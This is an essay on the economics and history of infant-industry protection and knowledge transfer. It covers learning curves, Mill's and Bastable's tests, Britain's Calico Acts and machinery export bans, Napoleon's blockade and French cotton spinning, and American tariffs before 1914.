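# Protection, Knowledge Transfer and Technological Catch-up, from Cotton Spinning to AI Chips

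## How a late starter can catch up, and how the claim can be tested

Technological catch-up happens when a country that lags in an industry closes the gap in productivity or technical ability with the leader. The leader works at or near the frontier, meaning the best technology in use anywhere at the time. A follower has an advantage because the machine or process it wants already exists, and somebody already knows how to run it. But the leader's firms have the experience, suppliers and customers, and can usually sell for less than it costs a newcomer to produce. Governments have tried to help their producers overcome this disadvantage since at least the eighteenth century, when European textile makers were competing with Indian cotton cloth. China's government is now trying to do the same for its makers of the processors that train AI models.

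Economists classify most of these attempts as industrial policy, meaning government action intended to change which activities an economy carries out. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, a survey of recent evidence, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) stress that such a policy always involves choice, because a government that promotes one activity implicitly declines to promote another. An infant industry is one that cannot yet match foreign rivals but might do so after a period of support. Most of the dispute is about whether it will.

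### What governments do

A tariff is a tax on imports. It lets home producers charge more, so buyers pay for the support. A quota caps the quantity of imports, which also raises the home price. A production subsidy uses public money to pay home producers for each unit they make, without changing the price buyers pay.

All of these help a home producer to sell, but none of them by itself brings in know-how. A firm can get that through a licence, by paying a foreign firm for the right to use its patents or designs, often with drawings and a visiting engineer included. Governments can also organise the learning by sending students abroad, hiring foreign experts, or running technical schools and model factories. Protection can exist without knowledge transfer, as when firms behind a high tariff keep using old methods, and some countries can get knowledge transfer with hardly any protection. Where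 a country had both, the growth of the industry doesn't show which of them caused it.

Tariffs are far more prominent in the historical debate than in current practice. Juhász and colleagues report that subsidies and export-related measures made up almost 90 per cent of industrial-policy measures counted worldwide from 2010 to 2022, while import tariffs made up less than 1.2 per cent. A grant to one firm counts the same as a programme for a whole sector, so these shares indicate which tools governments choose but are a poor measure of how much they spend.

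### The infant-industry argument

The argument for protecting new industries goes back to Alexander Hamilton in the United States and Friedrich List in Germany. It starts from learning by doing, which means that unit costs fall as production accumulates, because workers get faster and engineers find the bottlenecks. A country may therefore have high costs in an industry only because it started late. The English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill wrote in *The Principles of Political Economy* that one country's superiority over another in an industry "often arises only from having begun it sooner".

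This alone does not justify public support, because most new businesses lose money at first. If a firm expects its costs to fall far enough, it can borrow, sell at a loss while it learns, and repay the loan out of later profits. If nobody will lend, the reason may well be that the later profits would be too small, in which case the country would lose on the investment too. The case for support therefore depends on a market failure, meaning some reason why an investment that would benefit the country would be unprofitable for the investor.

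The usual candidate is a spillover, a benefit that one firm's activity gives to others without payment. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick explained the mechanism in his own *Principles of Political Economy*. A pioneer pays to train workers, wins over the first customers and finds out what goes wrong. Once the business begins to make money, other firms enter without having to repeat that spending. Competition then lowers the price to a level that covers the latecomers' costs but doesn't let the pioneer recover its early losses. A firm that foresees this won't go first. Mill had made the same point more briefly, writing that private investors can't be expected to bear the losses so that "their successors may be benefited by their ruin".

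The case for protection is strongest when knowledge spreads easily between firms within a country but not across borders. If the pioneer could keep what it learned, through secrecy or because it was the only producer, it could borrow to cover its early losses and repay the loan from later profits. If knowledge spread as easily across borders as within them, foreign experience would already have lowered the newcomer's costs. *When and how should infant industries be protected?* (Melitz 2005), the standard modern treatment, assumes complete spillovers within the country and none from abroad.

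Coordination failure is a different problem. Suppose a shipyard would be profitable if there were a steel mill nearby, and the mill would be profitable if there were a shipyard to buy its plate. Neither investor wants to go first, so neither plant gets built. Juhász and colleagues point out that the remedy may cost almost nothing. The government can bring the investors together and ask for simultaneous commitments, or it can guarantee their loans. If it is right that the plants would be profitable together, it never has to pay out on the guarantees.

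A market failure does not automatically justify a tariff. Grossman and Horn (1987), in *Infant-Industry Protection Reconsidered*, modelled an industry whose buyers cannot judge quality in advance, so a newcomer's lack of reputation is a real barrier to entry. Protection often made the resulting loss worse. The trade economist Robert Baldwin had objected in 1969 that a tariff raises the price for the pioneer and its imitators alike, and so gives the pioneer no new reason to pay for knowledge that the imitators will copy. His objection applies most where learning takes deliberate spending on trials or research. Where costs fall simply because a factory has produced more, anything that raises output also speeds up learning. Melitz models only this second kind of learning, and acknowledges that a policy aimed directly at creating and spreading knowledge would deserve separate study.

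### Two tests and a worked example

Mill accepted temporary protection only if the industry suited the country and there were good grounds for expecting it to manage without help after a time. In later editions he added that the protective duty should shrink during its final years. Economists call the requirement that an industry eventually survive without support Mill's test.

An industry can pass that test and still have been a bad investment. Charles Francis Bastable, an Irish economist, therefore added the condition that the later gains must exceed the cost of the protection. *Arvind Panagariya and Shruti Rajagopalan Talking Trade* dates this condition to 1887. Both the gains and the cost need discounting, because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere. If the import price is p, the home cost in year t is c(t), the discount rate is r and the industry makes one unit a year,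 the condition is that the sum of (p − c(t)) / (1 + r)^t over all years is above zero.

Suppose the first unit costs 100, cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, and imports sell at 60. The 20 per cent is an illustrative assumption. Real rates differ by industry, and economists have measured them for chips. After n doublings the cost is 100 × 0.8^n. This reaches 60 when n = ln 0.6 / ln 0.8, or about 2.3 doublings, when cumulative output is about 4.9 units. A unit can be any quantity. Here it is a year's output of a small industry, and learning is assumed to stop after the eighth year.

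| Year | Home cost | Against the import price of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 dearer |
| 2 | 80 | 20 dearer |
| 3 | 70.2 | 10.2 dearer |
| 4 | 64 | 4 dearer |
| 5 | 59.6 | 0.4 cheaper |
| 6 | 56.2 | 3.8 cheaper |
| 7 | 53.4 | 6.6 cheaper |
| 8 onwards | 51.2 | 8.8 cheaper |

The industry passes Mill's test in year five. By then the country has spent about 74 more than the same goods would have cost from abroad, and without discounting it would recover this in the fifteenth year. If the savings are counted for ever, the gains are worth about 140 against costs of about 72 at a discount rate of 5 per cent, but only 56 against costs of 70 at 10 per cent. With the same factory and workers, the gains exceed the costs only if the discount rate is below about 8.5 per cent.

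These figures assume a subsidy. A tariff adds a cost that falls on buyers. Suppose buyers take two units a year at a price of 60, one of them imported, and cut their purchases by a tenth of a unit for every rise of 10 in the price. To keep the home industry in business in year one, the government needs a tariff of 40. Buyers then take 1.6 units at 100 each and are worse off by 72. Of this, 40 covers the home producers' extra costs, 24 goes to the treasury as duty on the remaining imports, and 8 is the value buyers lose by purchasing less. The country's net cost for the year is 48, compared with 40 under a subsidy. Over the four years of protection, a tariff that falls in step with the cost gap adds about 10 to the discounted cost. This lowers the dividing line to about 7.7 per cent, so at 8 per cent an industry that passes Bastable's test with a subsidy fails it with a tariff.

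Economists have generally preferred subsidies for this reason, but subsidies are funded by taxes, which discourage economic activity. In the example, if tariff revenue replaces other taxes, the subsidy loses its year-one advantage once each 100 of tax costs the economy more than 12.5 in lost activity. The loss may well be higher than that in poor countries with weak tax systems. A government also has to cut a tariff or a subsidy as costs fall, which takes information about the pace of learning and a willingness to face political opposition. A fixed quota needs no such decision, because its effect weakens as home producers improve and buyers want fewer imports. Melitz finds that a quota almost always beats a tariff when governments cannot adjust their policies freely, and sometimes beats a subsidy.

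Sidgwick wrote that free traders usually objected to temporary protection on the ground that experience showed duties tend to stay once imposed. He fully accepted this point, but remarked that it was a political argument and did not refute the economic reasoning for temporary protection.

The example also favours the infant industry in two ways. First, it assumes a learning rate of 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, the industry would need to make nearly 29 units to match the import price. Second, like Melitz's model, it assumes that the foreign rival does not improve. If the import price fell by 5 per cent a year, a home industry making one unit a year would never catch up. The gap would narrow to about 9 in the eighth year and then widen. In an industry where technology advances quickly, a follower has to learn faster than the leader, which usually means producing on a large scale or getting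 the knowledge some other way.

Officials deciding on support know few of these numbers. The IMF's *Industrial Policy Can Lift Productivity—but Comes With Risks and Trade-offs* (2025) reports simulations in which support helps industries whose productivity rises with output, but warns that the traits that decide the outcome can be hard to determine in advance. Grjebine's *Industrial policy* (2025), which discusses the underlying IMF chapter, includes among these traits the size of the technology gap, firms' capacity to learn and market size. Slides from Development Asia (2026) note that different studies find the spillovers in different industries, and offer a rule of thumb instead: support activities that are new to the country and have a growing market. This is reasonable advice, but it is far from the calculation Bastable asked for.

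### Knowledge that travels and knowledge that does not

Late starters can import know-how as well as gain it from their own production, which is the only source a learning curve includes. Some kinds of know-how are much easier to transfer than others. Codified knowledge is written down in manuals, patents, papers or code, so people can easily carry it abroad. Tacit knowledge is what experienced people can do but cannot fully write down, such as telling from the sound of a machine that it is about to fail. Others learn it mainly by working alongside them.

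Westphal (1982), in *Fostering Technological Mastery by Means of Selective Infant-Industry Protection*, used case studies of firms in developing countries to show how much work remains after a technology arrives. A Brazilian steel company began with a plant that foreign contractors handed over more or less ready to run. Over the next seven years, its engineers more than doubled the plant's capacity with very little new investment and no extra workers, and they bought foreign technical help only where they lacked a skill. Westphal concluded that even in an efficient infant industry, costs might start at twice the competitive level and take up to a decade to come down. The case studies show that firms learned a great deal, but none that he knew of made clear whether the firms had become internationally competitive.

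They also show that learning is not automatic, since some firms made no effort to improve an imported process and saw no improvement. Economists use the term absorptive capacity for the skills and institutions that a country or firm needs to make use of foreign knowledge. These include engineers who can read the drawings, managers who will let them experiment, and schools that train more of both. Part of this capacity comes from earlier industries. Westphal notes that mastering one activity lowers the cost of starting related ones, sometimes enough to make a new industry competitive from the start.

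In the worked example, if licences and foreign engineers let the industry start at the cost of its third unit, about 70, the total excess cost would fall from 74 to 14, not counting the price of the licences. A country that arranges such a transfer may need very little protection, and a historian who credits its tariff with the whole result would greatly overestimate the tariff's effect.

### Why the record is hard to read

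Whether a policy worked depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. An earlier draft of the survey, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2023), describes the resulting stalemate. Supporters of industrial policy cite Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China. Opponents cite Latin America or Concorde, the costly Franco-British supersonic airliner, and argue that the East Asian countries could have grown even faster without the policies. More examples will not settle the dispute, because they don't show what would have happened without the policies.

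A clear effect on the chosen industry only partly shows whether a policy worked. In the published survey, Juhász and colleagues distinguish an effective policy, which moves investment or output in the intended direction, from a successful one, which also corrects a real market failure without doing too much damage elsewhere. For example, if a government doubles steel output when the neglected spillovers were in pharmaceuticals, its policy is effective but the money is wasted.

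From the 1980s onwards, economists compared many industries to see whether those with more support did better. They generally found that more subsidy or protection went with lower productivity, even in Japan and South Korea, and many took this as evidence against industrial policy. But governments choose which industries to support, and Juhász and colleagues use a small model to show how badly this can distort such comparisons.

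In the model, an industry's performance is g = A[1 − θ(1 − s)] − φα(s), where A is its underlying productivity, θ is the size of its market failure, and s is the share of that failure a subsidy offsets. The last term is the cost of intervening, which rises ever faster as the subsidy grows, and φ is larger where the government is less capable. Because of that cost, even an ideal government would not offset the whole failure.

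In an invented example, A is 10 and the cost of intervening is 5s². A government that cares only about performance will then set s equal to θ. In a country with such a government, one industry has a small market failure (θ = 0.2), gets a small subsidy and reaches a performance of 8.2. Another has a large failure (θ = 0.6), gets a large subsidy and reaches only 5.8. In a second country, the government rewards its friends. Both industries there have the small failure, but one has connections and gets the large subsidy anyway. Performance is 8.2 in the unconnected industry and 7.4 in the favoured one. An economist who sees only subsidies and performance will find that the heavily subsidised industry does worse in both countries. But the large subsidy raised performance from 4 to 5.8 in the first country and lowered it from 8 to 7.4 in the second.

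This is what Juhász and colleagues mean when they call rent-seeking governments, which serve special interests, "observationally equivalent" to developmental ones, which pursue growth. A positive correlation would be no more reliable, since officials may back industries that were about to grow anyway. The result weakens much of the older scepticism. Harrison and Rodríguez-Clare (2009), in *Trade, Foreign Investment, and Industrial Policy for Developing Countries*, found little evidence that countries benefit from policies that distort prices, and preferred "soft" measures aimed at coordination. Much of the research available to them relied on such correlations, which is a reason to give their conclusion less weight but not to believe the opposite.

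A natural experiment can partly supply the missing comparison. It is an event or accident of geography that shelters some producers more than others for reasons unrelated to their prospects, so the two groups can be compared. Napoleon's blockade of Britain sheltered cotton spinners in some parts of France more than in others. Juhász and colleagues also discuss Walker Hanlon's study of North American shipbuilding in the late nineteenth century, when British competitors could not easily reach the Great Lakes. Better-protected yards moved from wooden ships to metal ones, so protection seems to have sped up the adoption of a new technology. But there is little sign that these yards ever became competitive on world markets, as Mill's test requires.

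Such studies can establish that an industry can fail to develop under open trade and take root under temporary protection. They provide much less evidence about what happens when governments choose whom to support because, as Juhász and colleagues point out, they in effect measure the results of handing out subsidies at random. A sceptic can fairly reply to a good result that real subsidies go to whoever lobbies hardest, and a supporter can fairly reply to a bad one that nobody ever proposed random subsidies.

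Juhász and colleagues judge governments by whether they can stop backing failures, a less demanding test than whether they can pick winners, because any portfolio of risky bets will include some failures. The US Department of Energy guaranteed loans to Tesla, which survived as a result, and to the solar manufacturer Solyndra, which it kept supporting long after the company's prospects had gone. The slides from Development Asia raise the opposite concern, that governments may stop supporting winners too soon, and give the example of American green industrial policies, which Washington reversed after three years.

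## Britain's lead and its first imitators, 1700–1850

Britain was a follower in cotton before it became the leader. In 1700 the best cotton cloth came from India, and the printed and painted kinds, known as calicoes, were so popular with English buyers that wool and silk makers demanded protection. A century later British mills were spinning cotton yarn by machine more cheaply than anyone else could, and the French government had been paying spies to find out how. Parliament first kept out foreign cloth and later tried to stop British know-how from going abroad.

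### The Calico Acts

In 1700 Parliament banned printed calicoes from Asia for home use, but London printers got round the ban by printing plain Indian cloth, so in 1721 Parliament banned the wearing and household use of most printed cottons. This second act covered British cloth as well as Indian, which some well-known retellings miss, according to the pseudonymous economic-history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2017) in *The Calico Acts*. Manufacturers could still print for export, and could print mixed cotton and linen cloth for the home market through a loophole that Parliament made explicit in 1736. Parliament repealed the ban in 1774 but kept duties on Indian cloth, and these had reached 71 to 85 per cent by 1813.

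Several historians regard the acts as accidental infant-industry protection. Patrick O'Brien and two colleagues argued in 1991 that a reserved home market made the British industry bigger than it would otherwise have been, and that a bigger industry was more likely to produce inventions. Joseph Inikori and Prasannan Parthasarathi add that the same firms had to compete with Indian cloth in export markets, which pushed them to cut costs and improve quality.

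Pseudoerasmus doubts this, mainly because of how people made cloth at the time. British hand-spinners could not affordably produce cotton thread strong enough for the warp, the lengthwise threads that a loom holds tight. Weavers therefore used linen for the warp and cotton only for the cross-threads. The law thus favoured the old mixed cloth over printed all-cotton cloth, which it kept off the home market and which spinning machines would later make cheap. Expanding the cottage industry did not lower costs either. A spinning wheel cost about a shilling, or two to three days' earnings, and a thousand spinners were no more efficient than ten. British substitutes for Indian cloth probably used only about 10 per cent, and at most 17 per cent, of the raw cotton imported in 1765. The rest went into heavy cloths, ribbons and stockings, whose makers also wanted cheaper yarn.

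Printing was different because it took capital and skill, and Indian dyers were well ahead. Protection may have given British printers time to learn. In spinning, where the famous inventions were made, the objections are strong enough to make the Calico Acts a poor example of successful protection. Pseudoerasmus calls the opposite claim, that the Acts delayed mechanisation by decades, plausible but not demonstrated. Nobody has found a comparison that would settle it, and records from before the 1770s are sparse.

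### Keeping machines and workers at home

In the 1760s and 1770s British inventors produced three machines that spun many threads at once. James Hargreaves's jenny was small enough for a cottage. Richard Arkwright's water frame made cotton thread strong enough for the warp, and Samuel Crompton's mule made finer yarn. In 1718 Parliament had outlawed luring skilled workers abroad, and from 1774 it passed a series of acts against exporting cotton machinery. The machinery ban lasted until 1843. *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2023) dates the end of the emigration ban to 1825, though many accounts give 1843 for both.

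Officials found both bans hard to enforce. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses Board of Trade records to show that the policy became more contradictory and less enforceable over time, despite its administrators' ingenuity. One emigrant it cites, a cutler named Samuel Mearbeck, wrote home from Boston in 1817 that customs officers there had asked how he got out of England without swearing a false oath. He replied with a line of satirical verse saying that the man who imposes an oath is the one who makes it.

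Once workers could emigrate freely, the ban on exporting machinery gave them a reason to leave. In an 1826 Commons debate, recorded in Hansard as *exportation of machinery*, a speaker complained that manufacturers had been unable to fill orders worth £20,000 while workmen starved for lack of work. Meanwhile, the most skilled machine makers were emigrating to build the same equipment abroad.

Samuel Slater is the best-known emigrant from the years when leaving was still illegal. He had been apprenticed in Derbyshire to Jedediah Strutt, a partner of Arkwright's, and knew how to run a mill as well as how the machines fitted together. The BBC's *Industrial espionage* recounts that the law also forbade exporting machinery or plans. Slater therefore carried the designs in his head when he sailed for New York in 1789. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had bought locally built imitations of British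 spinning machines but could not get them to work properly. With help from local craftsmen, Slater had water-powered spinning running at Pawtucket by the end of 1790. Brown had lacked tacit knowledge, and one experienced person was enough to supply it because Rhode Island already had capital, carpenters and smiths.

France tried the same thing on a larger scale. Réka Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2015) cites historians' accounts that the state hired industrial spies, subsidised British machine builders for each set of machines they sold, and paid the wages of at least 100 foreign workers. Private firms did even more. François Bernard Boyer-Fonfrède recruited 12 engineers from Britain to build a six-storey mill in Toulouse. When they had finished, a firm in Aix hired three of them and one in the Gironde hired another. This is the kind of spillover Sidgwick described,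 because competitors gained engineers whom Boyer-Fonfrède had paid to find.

In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies, against some 18,000 in Britain. In the early 1800s French machine-spun yarn still cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London. France had the blueprints and some skilled people, but too few to spread the skills widely, and French spinners blamed British competition for their failure to grow. With imported knowledge but little effective protection from British yarn, France had developed a few mills but not a competitive industry.

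### What Hamilton and List proposed

As US Treasury Secretary, Alexander Hamilton sent Congress his *Report on the Subject of Manufactures* in December 1791, a year after Slater's machines started, and in it he praised the Rhode Island mill. For new industries, Hamilton preferred bounties, or subsidies to producers, partly because they do not raise prices as tariffs can, although the report is remembered as the founding text of American protectionism. He also recommended duties on some competing imports, duty-free entry for raw materials, rewards for people who brought in foreign inventions, and public money to help skilled workers immigrate. He wrote that continuing bounties for long-established manufactures "must almost always be of questionable policy", because it suggested that the industry had some natural handicap. Congress soon raised many of the duties he had asked for, but did not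 adopt his general programme of bounties.

Friedrich List, a German journalist who wrote for a Pennsylvania manufacturers' association in the 1820s, probably took the infant-industry idea from Hamilton. In *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), he put more emphasis on national power than Hamilton had, and thought a country's capacity to produce mattered more than its present wealth. He also accused Britain of using protection to get ahead and then urging free trade on others.

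List thought protection suited only nations capable of developing manufacturing, and he opposed protecting agriculture. He thought countries that could not yet build complicated machines should import them with little or no duty. In *Industrial Policy and National Security*, Reinert (2025) summarises List's position as that protection should be targeted, fall over time and have an end date. But List was fairly patient about the end date. He wrote that an industry lacked the basic conditions for success if it could not start behind a tariff of 40 to 60 per cent and then keep going behind one of 20 to 30 per cent. An industry could meet this standard and still fail Mill's test, which requires it to manage without help.

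List cited two episodes when politics had shut out British goods by accident, the American embargo of 1807 and Napoleon's blockade, and argued that new industries had made important advances in both. The Swedish economist Eli Heckscher replied in 1922 that the blockade had produced only short-lived "hothouse" growth. The French historian François Crouzet sided with List in the 1960s, but no one had a good test of the argument until Juhász collected data on individual French regions.

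### Napoleon's blockade as an experiment

France and Britain went to war in 1803, and in 1806 Napoleon declared a blockade of Britain. The Royal Navy was too strong for him to close British ports, so he tried to stop British goods from landing anywhere on the Continent. His troops and customs officers controlled the coast of the French Empire well, but smugglers brought British goods in through other countries.

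How much this affected a French region depended on its location. British goods had previously reached northern France by a short sea crossing. Now they had to go through the North Sea island of Heligoland or the Swedish port of Gothenburg and then overland through Germany, or come up from the south. Southern France was much easier to supply, because the French Mediterranean fleet had never recovered from its losses during the Revolution, Britain held Gibraltar and Malta, and the Spanish revolt of 1808 opened a land route over the Pyrenees. British exports to northern Europe fell to about a third of their peak, while those to the Mediterranean quadrupled.

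To measure the change, Juhász used the shipping newspaper *Lloyd's List* to work out which ports were in use, then calculated the cheapest route from London to each department, the main French administrative unit. Because transport by water was much cheaper, she counted a kilometre at sea as 0.15 kilometres on land. On this measure, the average distance from London rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres, with the largest proportional increases in the north-west and the smallest in the south-east.

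She then used prefects' reports to Paris to count spindles, the parts of a spinning machine that each twist one thread. The French Empire had about 380,000 mechanised spindles in 1803 and 1.4 million in 1812. In 1803 the two largest spinning departments were around Lyon, but by 1812 the two largest were on or near the English Channel. Several departments near the Spanish border declined outright, and their prefects reported that modern firms had gone bankrupt.

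Northern departments might have differed from southern ones in many ways before the war, so comparing their levels in 1812 would prove little. Juhász used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes. Her equation is

S(i,t) = α(i) + δ(t) + γ ln D(i,t) + ε(i,t)

where S is the number of spindles per thousand inhabitants in department i in year t, and D is the distance from London along the cheapest route. The term α(i) absorbs everything about a department that stayed the same, δ(t) absorbs anything that affected all departments equally, and ε(i,t) is the unexplained remainder. That leaves γ, the effect of extra distance, which she estimated at 33 for the 88 departments with figures for both years. If the distance doubled for one department and tripled for another, the second should have gained 33 × ln(3/2), or about 13, more spindles per thousand people. Moving from a department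 a quarter of the way up the ranking of distance increases to one three-quarters of the way up predicts a gain about as large as the average department's whole capacity in 1812.

The main concern is that something else may have boosted northern cotton at the same time. Juhász found no similar pattern in wool spinning or leather tanning, which had traded less with Britain and had no new technology. Her rough reconstruction of 1794 to 1803 shows a slight northern advantage, but this largely disappears once she accounts for access to large towns. The result also holds when she controls for coal, streams, literacy and nearby universities. Government favour is an unlikely explanation too, since Napoleon disliked cotton because France had to import it. He taxed raw cotton heavily and offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax instead.

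### What lasted after 1815

To estimate long-run effects, Juhász used only the part of each department's 1812 capacity that the change in distance could predict. This avoids crediting the blockade with advantages that good spinning locations had anyway. The table shows her estimates and the growth of the national industry.

| Year | Later spindles for each extra one in 1812 | With local controls | National total as a multiple of 1812 |
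|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 2.5 | 3.4 | about 3 |
| 1887 | 5.2 | 6.3 | almost 5 |

The results usually quoted, about 3 spindles in 1840 and 5 to 6 in 1887, may mostly reflect the growth of French spinning as a whole, which tripled by 1840 and had grown almost fivefold by 1887 (last column). A department that simply kept its share of the industry would show nearly the same numbers, so they don't establish that each protected spindle led to several more. That is still striking persistence for machines that were cheap and wore out quickly.

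The sizes of the effects are also uncertain. The distance changes predict 1812 capacity only loosely, with a test statistic between 3 and 8, below the usual minimum of 10. Even if the standard error is accurate, the first figure in the table could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.7. When Juhász related later capacity directly to the change in distance, the link was fairly clear for 1887 and weak for 1840.

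All these spindle figures come from the 2015 working paper. The abstract of the published version, *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018, *American Economic Review*), confirms the lasting effect on spinning but gives no multiples, so the figures are best treated as working-paper estimates.

The wider benefit faded. According to the abstract, departments that had gained spindles from the blockade had higher industrial value added per head up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later. In the working paper, ten extra spindles per thousand people in 1812 were associated with about 7 per cent more industrial value added per head in 1860. By 1896 the estimate was under 3 per cent, and Juhász could not distinguish it from zero. These departments went on spinning cotton, but they no longer had more industry overall than others. One possible reason is that other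 industries could use little of the knowledge gained from cotton. Pseudoerasmus, in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, cites research describing cotton as a technological dead end that needed few educated workers.

### Was it a hothouse?

If Heckscher was right, the northern mills should have withered once normal trade resumed. They survived, but trade did not return to normal. France banned British cotton and woollen cloth for another 45 years, until a commercial treaty in 1860, and then imposed tariffs of 20 to 30 per cent.

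The ban covered the whole country, so it cannot easily explain why spinning kept growing in the north while it shrank in the south. The most likely explanation is that northern firms had built up skills, suppliers and workers during the blockade. Consistent with this, Juhász found that in 1840 mills had higher output per worker where the blockade had left more spinning nearby. The ban matters much more for Mill's test, because the northern mills' success against southern ones does not show whether they could have competed with Lancashire.

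Exports are the best evidence that some of them could, because a tariff at home cannot make foreigners buy. France went from being a net importer of cotton goods before the wars to a net exporter by the end of the blockade, although smuggled imports make the wartime figures unreliable. Exports kept rising after 1815, both in absolute terms and relative to Britain's, and by 1828 cotton made up 7.5 per cent of all French exports. However, these figures cover all cotton goods, and French printed cloth may have sold for its design even if its yarn was expensive.

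Yet Pseudoerasmus quotes estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that in the late 1850s a French cotton spinner produced only about 40 per cent as much as a British one, roughly what a British spinner had produced in 1830. French yarn and cloth cost about 25 per cent more than British, even though French wages were more than a third lower. Much of the spinning counted as mechanised in the data used hand-turned machines, and as late as the 1840s the typical French spinning firm had no steam-powered machines. Pseudoerasmus suspects that the long import ban helped to keep the industry backward.

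The evidence gives both sides some support. The price gap fell from at least 100 per cent before the blockade to about 25 per cent half a century later, so France had probably caught up a good deal, though the two figures don't cover quite the same goods. But after more than 50 years of protection, the industry as a whole still could not match British prices, and on that evidence it had not passed Mill's test by 1860. Juhász, replying to Pseudoerasmus, agreed that France was uncompetitive in cloth but found it hard to see how it would otherwise have moved into factory production so early.

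Her regional comparison cannot prove that reply, because it measures how much better the north did than the south. If the blockade had merely moved mills from Toulouse to Rouen and left the national total unchanged, the comparison would still show a large effect of protection. Relocation can't explain all of the effect, since the national total almost quadrupled. But the term δ(t) removes whatever was common to all departments, so the estimates don't show how much of the national growth the blockade caused. To study that, Juhász had to compare countries. In 1850 France and Belgium, both inside Napoleon's empire until 1815, still had more cotton spinning than the rest of the Continent. This fits Crouzet's view, but a handful of countries that differed in many other ways is far weaker evidence than 88 departments.

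France also had advantages that many followers lack. By 1806 it had spent decades spying and hiring, and it could build the simple early machines itself. Juhász and Steinwender contrast this with Chinese cotton mills during the First World War, when British goods again stopped arriving. The more protected Chinese districts showed little extra growth until the war ended, because their mills depended on British machinery, which had also stopped arriving. Juhász draws a similar lesson from her own study, warning that protection can be "an extremely blunt tool" where the underlying conditions are missing. She also said in the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018) that the argument only really works for countries behind the frontier.

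Nobody has applied Bastable's test to the blockade. In one northern department, yarn of a common grade sold during the blockade for two to three times its earlier London price, partly because raw cotton had become so expensive. French weavers and their customers paid that price for years, and continued to pay more than British buyers until at least 1860. The offsetting gain was several decades of higher industrial output in the favoured departments, though some of it may have displaced output elsewhere in France.

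## Tariffs and the rise of American industry, 1860–1914

Congress protected American manufacturers with tariffs for decades, whereas French spinners had owed their early protection to a war. During those decades the United States became one of the world's leading industrial countries. Its share of world manufactured exports rose from 2 per cent in 1872 to 14 per cent in 1913, while its tariffs averaged about 35 per cent. *Did Tariffs Make American Manufacturing Great?* (Klein and Meissner, 2024), which reports these figures, is the most detailed attempt so far to find out whether the tariffs caused this success.

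Congress raised tariffs steeply to pay for the Civil War of 1861–65, and afterwards could not agree on lowering them. It made small cuts in 1872 and reversed them in 1875. The McKinley Tariff of 1890 raised many rates, a Democratic Congress lowered them in 1894, and the Republicans raised them again in 1897. Members traded votes, so protection spread over a wide range of goods. Klein and Meissner found no sign that any part of the government had the kind of plan for choosing industries that Hamilton and List had wanted. The American record is therefore much better evidence about tariffs shaped by lobbyists than about a policy that picks young industries and sets an end date.

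### Chang's ladder and Irwin's reply

The economist Ha-Joon Chang used the United States as a leading example in his 2002 book *Kicking Away the Ladder*, whose title comes from List's complaint about Britain. In a shorter version for Foreign Policy In Focus (2003), Chang argues that virtually all of today's rich countries promoted infant industries while catching up, then urged free trade on countries that were still poor. Average American tariffs on manufactures were 35 to 45 per cent in 1820 and still 44 per cent in 1913. Britain, whose tariffs were 45 to 55 per cent in 1820, abolished most of them only once it was far ahead. President Ulysses Grant reportedly predicted that America would also adopt free trade within 200 years, after getting all it could out of protection.

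Chang's table shows that countries could industrialise without high tariffs. In 1875 the average rate was 4 to 6 per cent in both Germany and Switzerland, and treaties held Japan to about 5 per cent until 1911. Chang accepts this, and says that Germany and Japan promoted industry mostly by other means. Even for the United States, the policies he lists include public schooling, agricultural research and land grants to railways. The broader claim that governments promoted industry through a range of policies is easier to defend than one about tariffs, but much harder to test, because nearly any active government fits it.

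In a review of Chang's *Kicking Away the Ladder*, the Dartmouth trade historian Douglas Irwin (2004) objects that Chang looked only at countries that became rich. He compares this to a doctor who finds that some long-lived people smoked but never checks whether people who died young smoked more. The United States also began with high literacy, widespread land ownership, secure property and a huge internal market without trade barriers, and Irwin thinks it would have grown under almost any trade policy. He also rejects the charge that rich countries now prevent poor ones from using protection. World trade rules let poor countries protect selected industries, he argues, and many stopped doing so because the results were disappointing.

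The objection about missing failures is strong, and it applies well beyond Chang. Juhász and Steinwender, who are more sympathetic to industrial policy, also complain that economists know very little about the nineteenth-century attempts that failed. But a list of American advantages shows only that the country could have grown without tariffs, not how much the tariffs added to growth or took away from it.

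### Where the growth came from

In *Tariffs and Growth in Late Nineteenth Century America*, Irwin (2001) notes that the American economy grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 1870 to 1913, against 1.9 per cent in free-trading Britain. Much of the difference came from faster population growth, to which immigration contributed. Income per head also grew faster in America, at 1.8 per cent a year against 1.0, but the capital stock grew more than three times as fast as Britain's. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and capital cannot explain, rose by 0.33 per cent a year in the United States and 0.31 per cent in Britain.

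Nor was manufacturing the sector in which America overtook Britain, as Irwin shows with estimates by the economic historian Stephen Broadberry.

| Sector | US output per worker, about 1870 (Britain = 100) | About 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 183 | 203 |
| Agriculture | 87 | 103 |
| Transport and communications | 110 | 217 |
| Utilities | 56 | 150 |
| Distribution | 67 | 120 |
| All sectors | 92 | 121 |

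In 1870, American factory workers already produced nearly twice as much as British ones. By this measure, American manufacturing as a whole was not an infant industry, although high wages and expensive materials could still make its goods more expensive than British ones. The large later gains in productivity relative to Britain came in railways, utilities and shops, which faced no imports for a tariff to keep out.

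Tariffs could have helped indirectly by encouraging investment. The revenue let the government pay off its Civil War debt, which freed savings for private use. Irwin cites an estimate that national output in 1890 would have been 2 to 4 per cent lower without these repayments. But another tax could have raised the same money. Tariffs also added around 40 per cent to the price of imported machinery. The economist Bradford De Long calculated that the resulting loss of investment may have lowered productivity by 5 per cent or more in the long run.

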